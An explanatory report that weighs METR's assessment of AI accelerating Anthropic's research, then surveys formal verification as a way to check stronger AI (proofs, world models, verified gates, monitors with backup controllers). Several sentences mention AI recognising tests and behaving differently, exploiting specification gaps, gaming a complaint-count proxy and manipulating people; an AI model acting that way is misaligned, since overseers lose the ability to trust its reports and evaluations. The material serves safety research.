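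All these figures describe well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. METR is uncertain how far they apply to other work. Anthropic's models are approaching full marks on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

### AI's share of the acceleration

Anthropic could have sped up because it had more chips, more staff, better ideas or more help from AI. To separate these causes, one has to check whether each input began to grow faster. Anthropic was already adding computing power before October 2025, and its earlier pace reflected that growth, so more chips can explain the speedup only if their supply began to grow faster. METR checked this for the computing power used in training and was confident that it was not the cause.

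The same reasoning applies to staff. METR reviewed headcount data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. Neither check rules out a shift of chips towards experiments, or a good idea that people would have had anyway. An acceleration that Epoch AI reported in April came from reasoning models, which people invented. Those models first appeared in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so they cannot easily explain a rise above that baseline, though a later advance of the same kind could.

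METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's help would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November forecast. With the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers, the same 80% share gives only about 1.3.

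So far AI has helped people who still do the research themselves. METR found that AI cannot yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment at Epoch AI, in which recent models were asked to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved at most 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments.

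### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

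Outsiders can therefore argue about the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on much of the reasoning about AI's share. Publishing everything might not settle the matter either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR's independence was limited in other ways. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

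It is hard to say which result Anthropic would prefer. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could please investors and support Amodei's case, but it could also bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

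To meet the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic probably already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above 2, so the public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

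In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

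### Anthropic's own figures

Five months before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic published three much larger numbers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company reported that:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.
- The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
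- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

Each of these overstates how much faster research has become. The 80% figure measures who wrote the code, not how much work was saved. An engineer might spend a morning working out what a program should do, have Claude write it in a minute, and spend the afternoon checking it. Claude would have written all of the code but may have saved the engineer very little time.

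The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used data from an early-2025 trial in which developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the middle value of 1.83, eight times as many lines is about 4.4 times as much useful code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and code per person still rose to eight times the old level by mid-2026.

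People also use AI to write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it was probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time would have cost.

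The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own work, which they do badly. In the early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff have better tools and more practice, so they may not make the same error, but the company still thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

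Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* illustrates how large a true fourfold productivity gain would be with a scenario in which every technical employee has no AI but does four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having that much effect.

Randomised trials would be better evidence than self-reports, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part because they would have to do some of the work without AI. Those who expect the most help from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so a trial would underestimate its effect. Some developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

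Anthropic also published results that relate more directly to research itself. One standard test asks a model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done poorly, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. But newer models score higher on the same test, which is some evidence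 that AI is improving at choosing experiments as well as running them.

### Amdahl's law

Even a real eightfold speed-up in coding could have a small effect on research, because researchers do other things too. Amdahl's law, originally about computers with many processors, gives the size of the effect. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

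1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of coding and five of planning, discussion and interpreting results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes about four and a half days instead of five weeks, but the project still takes more than five and a half weeks.

| Speed-up in coding | Coding was 25% of the work | Coding was 50% | Coding was 75% |
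|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Instant | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |

Once coding is fast, speeding up the other work a little helps more than speeding up coding further. In the middle column, where coding is half the work and already eight times as fast, making coding instant raises the total speedup from 1.8 to 2. Making the other half 30% faster instead raises it to 2.2.

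The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they can shift towards work that AI has sped up. Kwa shows that, if the eightfold figure is taken at face value, Anthropic's staff must have done something like this. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, total code could at most double.

Kwa instead uses a formula in which more code can partly make up for less of other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the gain in output is the square root of the gain in code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If AI helps less with the most important code and writes wordier code, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5,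 though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

Research output also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the labour speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. Eight times as much code becomes 2.8 times as much research labour, which by this formula makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's own statements in the spring fit this pattern. Its staff estimated a fourfold gain in output, but the company put AI's effect on overall progress well short of a doubling and said that AI was helping mostly with engineering and less with research judgement.

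People who doubt that AI will advance very rapidly often rely on Amdahl's law, as the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* does. The law is a good reason not to assume that research speeds up as much as coding does. It is a weaker reason to expect a permanent limit on the speed-up of research, because the limit rises whenever AI takes over another part of the work.

### Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

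A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to take a different view. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true, because AI can do much of the work without making progress faster than before. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so that people working without AI would now advance at only 75% of their former pace. If AI makes up the other quarter, the index rises at the same rate as before, and AI accounts for a quarter of the gains. A company can also release models more often while each one improves by less. Conditions may also have changed after the data behind the October finding were collected. For the period it covers, though, the October finding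 deserves more weight, because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while the November statement is an executive's judgement in an interview.

The 88% figure is also compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because a person can steer nearly every change while AI writes nearly all the code. The pace of research depends on how long this steering takes, which neither figure measures.

Google DeepMind's steady trend is harder to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled. Anthropic may have gained more from using AI, or found other improvements that Google DeepMind had not. The companies also use different indexes, and the difference in benchmarks could hide an acceleration at Google DeepMind or exaggerate the one at Anthropic. METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, falls between the two results. It makes a general doubling of the pace of AI progress look unlikely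 so far, even if Anthropic's acceleration is real.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra takes METR's estimate as a starting point and works backwards to find how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both computing power and software. If each supplied half of the old pace, and computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
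2. Better software depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at around 10.

A tenfold speed-up here means that every researcher does ten days' work in one day, including reading, thinking and talking. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the latest internal models.

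That agreement is weak support because self-reports have been so unreliable. The tenfold figure is also very sensitive to METR's estimate. If computing power and software each supplied half of the old pace, and progress had really sped up by a factor of 1.4, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast as before, and the second step would give a labour speed-up of only about threefold.

Amdahl's law also makes a tenfold speed-up look high. If the mix of work stays the same, a speed-up that large is possible only if less than a tenth of the work still takes as long as before. This seems hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI cannot yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training. Kwa used the code Anthropic produced in the second quarter of 2026 to estimate a speed-up of less than threefold, although Anthropic has had stronger models since then. If tenfold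 is too high, either labour matters more to software progress than Cotra assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers, who then build better models sooner. The essay's subtitle gives superintelligence within a year as the result of a "naive extrapolation".

A simple calculation shows where a date like that can come from. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of progress at the old pace each year, and its pace doubles after each further year's worth. The first year's worth then takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as with Chalmers's chip designers, so all of them together take one year. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth, the total is two years. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before,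 the doublings stay six months apart, and the pace grows fourfold a year, which is still very fast.

METR's figure of 1.9 cannot show which of these is closest, because it compares the average pace of two periods. It would be the same if Anthropic had moved to a new steady pace a year ago. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, which may be more informative. The frictions in the growth models, such as the time needed for training runs, could matter much more at ten times the old pace than at twice the old pace.

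Still, recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A one-year timeline is an extreme reading of the evidence, but METR's result is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously than a year ago.

### What researchers expected

AI researchers disagreed about where automation would lead even before this acceleration. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

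Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI would first make researchers faster, then take over parts of their projects, and finally run whole cycles of research. One academic predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". The researchers disagreed much more about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

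The company researchers knew more about what their newest systems could do, but they may have been more likely to believe in the technology they had chosen to build. The sample was also unrepresentative, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement and asked participants to suggest others. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of informed opinion than of how common each view is.

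The researchers also predicted who would get to use AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected restricted access mostly cited competition and scarce computing power, since a chip that is serving customers cannot also run experiments. Those who expected a release cited investors' desire for revenue. As METR's assessment shows, this matters for measurement because if the strongest models stay inside a company, public benchmarks will show an acceleration late or not at all.

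Faster research inside a company also need not change the rest of the world at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

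METR's findings are consistent with this view. The measured acceleration is on well-specified tasks, and a hospital or a court cannot adopt a new model just because Anthropic built it sooner. AI companies are the hardest case for this view because they have the best models, staff who know how to use them and strong reasons to reorganise around them, so they may adapt far faster than other organisations. Still, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI do the checking, and slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent this.

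## Using a weaker AI to prove that a stronger one is safe

When AI checks the work of other AI, people need a reason to trust the result. A mathematical proof can provide one, because a person can accept it without trusting whoever wrote it. Checking a proof takes very little ability, even when finding it requires a lot. A weak system could therefore confirm that a much stronger one is safe, even if the stronger one wrote the proof itself.

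### Why the prover need not be trusted

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describe the search for a proof as a needle-in-a-haystack problem, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. If a proof of 40 steps allows two choices at each step, there are about a trillion candidates. The prover's ability matters a great deal in this search, because guessing the right halfway point leaves two proofs of 20 steps to find, with about two million candidates between them.

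Checking requires only one pass through the finished proof. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a 300-line checker whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People can read 300 lines carefully. Once they trust the checker and the computer that runs it, they can trust a proof it accepts equally whether it came from a deceptive AI or an honest mathematician.

Consider a controller for a water heater that must never let the water exceed 80°C. Once a minute, the controller reads the temperature. It turns the heater on if the water is below 70°C and off otherwise. The engineers assume that:

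- while the heater is on, the water warms by at most 4 degrees a minute
- in the first minute after the heater turns off, the water warms by at most 2 degrees, because the element is still hot
- after that, the water does not warm until the heater comes on again

The water starts at 20°C with the heater cold. Knowing only that the water is at or below the 80°C limit now isn't enough to prove that it will still be in a minute, because water at 79°C with a hot element could reach 81°C. The controller never lets that situation arise, but a checker can't assume this. The prover has to find a stronger claim that excludes it: the water never exceeds 76°C, and it is below 74°C whenever the heater was on during the last minute.

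The claim is true at the start. The checker then has to confirm that it stays true for one more minute in each of three cases:

| Water now | Heater in the last minute | Heater in the next minute | Water a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70°C | On or off | On | Below 74°C |
| From 70°C to just under 74°C | On | Off | Below 76°C |
| From 70°C to 76°C | Off | Off | At most 76°C |

These three comparisons cover every possible history of the heater, however long it runs. Checking the proof does not require knowing how the prover found 74 and 76. If the prover had offered 72 instead of 74, the checker would have rejected the proof, since water just under 70°C can warm to just under 74°C.

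The proof does not show that the real heater behaves as the engineers assumed. If a hot element actually adds 7 degrees, the water can reach almost 81°C, even though every line of the proof is correct. Most of the dispute about proving AI safe is over assumptions like this one, and over whether "never exceed 80°C" has any equivalent for an AI that acts in the world.

### Omohundro's scaffolding strategy

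Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, proposed a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy" in which developers start with highly constrained systems and move step by step to more powerful and flexible ones, with provable confidence in safety at each step. The early systems may run only on specified hardware and use only the resources they are given. They may not copy themselves or improve themselves in uncontrolled ways. Omohundro expected intelligent systems to be very helpful in building verified foundations, if people first had a basis for using them safely.

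The early limits are relatively easy to prove because they concern computers, which follow exact rules. A small, verified operating system could enforce a memory limit even if no one understood the AI running on it. The limit would also hold for a much more capable AI, as long as the hardware worked as specified.

The strategy is harder to apply to systems that engage directly with the world, because safety is harder to specify for them. An AI that advises a government, for example, can do great harm while staying within its memory limit. Omohundro acknowledged this problem and left the methods for later. A better prover helps people find proofs, but they still have to decide what it should prove. If the successor is also supposed to act on proofs, a result in logic called Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty.

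*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes a similar chain in which the weaker system questions the stronger one. In the simplest example, someone claims that two wallets have different colours, and a colour-blind person wants to check. The colour-blind person repeatedly hides the wallets, swaps them or not at random, and asks which is which. Someone who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so their chance of getting through 20 rounds is about one in a million. Carlson suggests that people could question the first generation of human-level AI this way, and that each generation could then question the next.

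The method works for the wallets because the questioner knows whether they were swapped. Computer scientists have found similar methods for some precise mathematical claims, but nobody has a list of questions with known answers that would expose an unsafe AI. Carlson concedes that the chain gives only a "weak proof" of safety across generations, because the field has no precise definition of safety.

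### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea to most of the world's critical technology. They rely on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Under their plan:

1. AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
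3. AI writes a program that uses the discoveries, and proves that it meets the specification.
4. Tamper-resistant hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

The hardware would include drones and DNA synthesis machines as well as the chips that run AI. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, for example, the synthesis machine would not make it without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread it would not fly.

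Tegmark and Omohundro expect that people will generally deploy ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. They think neural networks are better than other software at learning, but have no special advantage at running an algorithm once they have learned it. A language model could write the algorithm as code, or another AI could inspect the trained network and extract it. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data.

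Addition has a short, exact algorithm, but many other tasks that networks perform may not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to a physicist who can program a way to steer a rocket, but not the way their brain recognises their mother. Verified code may therefore replace only part of what a network can do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds predicts that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and people will need another way to make the networks safe.

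Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only guaranteed path to controlling very capable AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof must be possible to violate, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

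This is true in principle, but a proof can exist and be far too long to write down. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody could check them one at a time. A violation can be just as hard to find. Encryption relies on this difficulty, because a key that unlocks the message always exists but attackers cannot find it. So people cannot be certain a system is safe without a proof, but an AI will not necessarily break every system that lacks one.

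### Guaranteed safe AI

The following year Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of approaches. They accept any AI, including an opaque neural network, if three components together provide a quantitative guarantee about it. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Each component can be more or less rigorous:

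| Component | In the heater example | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The limits on how fast the water warms | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | Never exceed 80°C | None | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | The check of the three cases | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and understand |

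Dalrymple and colleagues think a system can be safe without the strongest version of all three. The world model could be a set of probabilistic models that AI generates and human experts audit. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and society would decide how much risk to accept.

They argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance for powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI could also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Bridge building shows how much a theory can help. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. AI is a harder case, though, because it may look for gaps in its specification, and the demands on it are harder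 to measure than the load on a bridge.

### Specifying "safe"

People can already write precise specifications for some valuable properties without having to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, because the effect of advice depends on who receives it and what they do next. People also disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might then reduce complaints without reducing harm. An AI could instead learn a specification from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most such data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different sets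 of preferences.

Even software can be hard to specify when it affects other software. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database over the internet. The programmer could prove that the program behaves as intended and resists attack, but it would be much harder to prove that no sequence of those requests triggers an unknown bug in an old version of the database. The proof would have to cover every system the program might contact, and the checker does not have their code.

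AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree, but it could also introduce mistakes that people miss. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that formal specifications translated from ordinary language usually follow the rules of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning. A proof that a system meets a mistranslated specification gives false assurance.

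A system can also meet its specification for a useless reason. For example, if the specification requires the heater to be off whenever the alarm is on, a controller whose alarm never turns on meets it. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a failure like this, where the software passes every check while the behaviour that matters goes unmonitored. It recommends also checking that each safety property applies to situations that can occur.

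### Whether the world model matches the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They had not proved that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

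Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain.

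One reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed checking something much narrower, such as whether a machine is making a known pathogen. That check seems achievable, and it would stop someone from ordering smallpox, but not the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, who use AI to design a virus that is not on any list. A more ambitious guarantee that also covered new viruses would need a model of the human body.

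Supporters mainly reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound over-approximation, which means it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. The heater model is an example if its assumptions are true, because it sets only an upper limit on how much the water can warm in a minute. The proof doesn't need the shape of the tank or the movement of each water molecule.

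This is a good answer for physical systems whose behaviour engineers can bound, but less convincing for people. If the model allows a person to respond to a message in any way, almost any message might lead to harm, so the verifier will approve none of them. If the model excludes some responses, someone has to justify excluding them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which matters because advanced AI might be especially good at manipulating people.

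Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. So if AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, an adequate world model should be possible. But this shows only that a dangerous AI might contain such a model. People would still need one of their own that they could audit.

Small errors in the model can add up quickly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the specification will hold with probability at least

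(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose an AI acts once a second and ε is one in 10,000. The guarantee falls to 90% after 17 minutes and to 37% in less than three hours. To keep it at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion.

Supporters therefore suggest verifying an AI for a short period, then verifying it again or switching to a safe mode. A monitor would compare the world model's predictions with what happened. If the two differed, a simpler backup controller would take over. The verifier would then only have to show that the backup could still recover after the AI's next few actions. With the water heater, the AI could save energy in any way, provided that the ordinary thermostat could always take over in time to keep the water below 80°C. This approach suits power grids and aircraft, which have safe states to return to. It does not help with actions that no backup can undo, such as publishing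 a secret.

Dickson adds that a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesis machine, but would have to take the machine apart to confirm that its circuits match the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot even take the machine apart. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-detecting hardware for this reason. Such hardware would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to inspect the factories that made it.

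Both sides agree that proofs about powerful AI would not provide certainty. Dickson accuses supporters of expecting failure rates of 0%, while Martinez Suñe replies that their approach requires only a measurable limit on the probability of harm. The 2024 framework supports this reply, but Dickson's accusation has some basis, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written of a "guaranteed solution to the control problem". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that such work deserves serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed. Hatfield-Dodds also favours some investment, but doubts that adding a world model solves much. Developers would still have to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they analysed the threats directly.

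### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through a fixed sequence of calculations, so in principle a computer could settle any precise question about its outputs, but the number of cases makes this difficult. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Three hundred of these units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

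Verification tools avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. Suppose two units each output a copy of the same number, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero. A simple tool that tracks each unit separately uses only the range of each output, so it calculates that the difference is between −1 and 1. That bound is correct but loose, and in a network with many layers, the bounds can become too loose to prove anything useful.

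Most existing proofs therefore cover narrow properties of fairly small networks. A typical property is local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular image will alter the network's label for it. An unsigned overview, Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, puts the upper limit at around a million neurons in specialised cases. This limit is rough because the difficulty depends on the property and the network's design. Even a proof of robustness for a huge network would not show that it was safe, since the original label could be wrong.

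Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small modern model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. These tools also have to reproduce the way computers round numbers, because a proof that assumed exact arithmetic would be about a slightly different network. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1.

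One way around this is to train a network together with evidence that it is safe. Engineers already use Lyapunov functions, quantities that keep falling until a system comes to rest, as a pendulum's energy does under friction. If a system has one, engineers know it will settle without having to trace every path it could take. AI can search for such a function for a neural network that controls a machine, and a small checker can then confirm that it works. Finding the function is the hard part, as with the number 74 in the heater proof. This approach is promising for controllers of physical systems with known equations, but no one has an equivalent quantity that would show that a language model is honest.

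Another option is to leave the network unverified and put a verified gate between it and the world. The network proposes an action, and the gate allows it only if it meets fixed rules. For example, a gate could guarantee that an AI agent never sends money to an account outside an approved list, however intelligent or deceptive the agent is. *Containment Verification* develops this approach for agents that act through software. Its guarantees cover only actions that can be described precisely and that the gate can recognise, so a gate could block an email to the wrong person but not a manipulative email to the right one. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the software, not the running program, and it leaves out timing and hardware faults.

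Gates can also make an agent less useful without making the result safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study in which blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete its tasks safely.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, is about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide in finite time, for every possible program, whether it has the property. People who claim that mathematics has already shown AI verification to be impossible are usually referring to this theorem.

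*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this kind of result to a gatekeeper that reads AI-written programs before they run. The rule is that a program must never open a certain vault. For any calculation that might go on forever, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and opens the vault if it finishes. That program is safe only if the calculation never ends. A gatekeeper that could recognise every safe program could therefore recognise every endless calculation, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

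For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and this was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November. The program looked safe in tests of up to a million steps.

What a gatekeeper can confirm depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can it eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every compliant program? |
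|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, by watching until it happens | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program is given | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

However, these results concern a gatekeeper that must judge every possible program correctly. They leave a lot of room for proofs about AI:

- **Particular programs.** A prover can still show that a specific program is safe, as with the heater controller.
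- **Refusing when unsure.** A gatekeeper can refuse anything that comes without a valid proof. It will turn away some safe programs, but it need not admit any unsafe ones.
- **Designing for proof.** Developers can write programs in a form that is easy to verify. Omohundro gave this reply in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adding that nobody needs to verify software in general.
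- **Time limits.** If a rule covers only the first million steps, a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict by running the program that far. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, use nearly the whole time limit.

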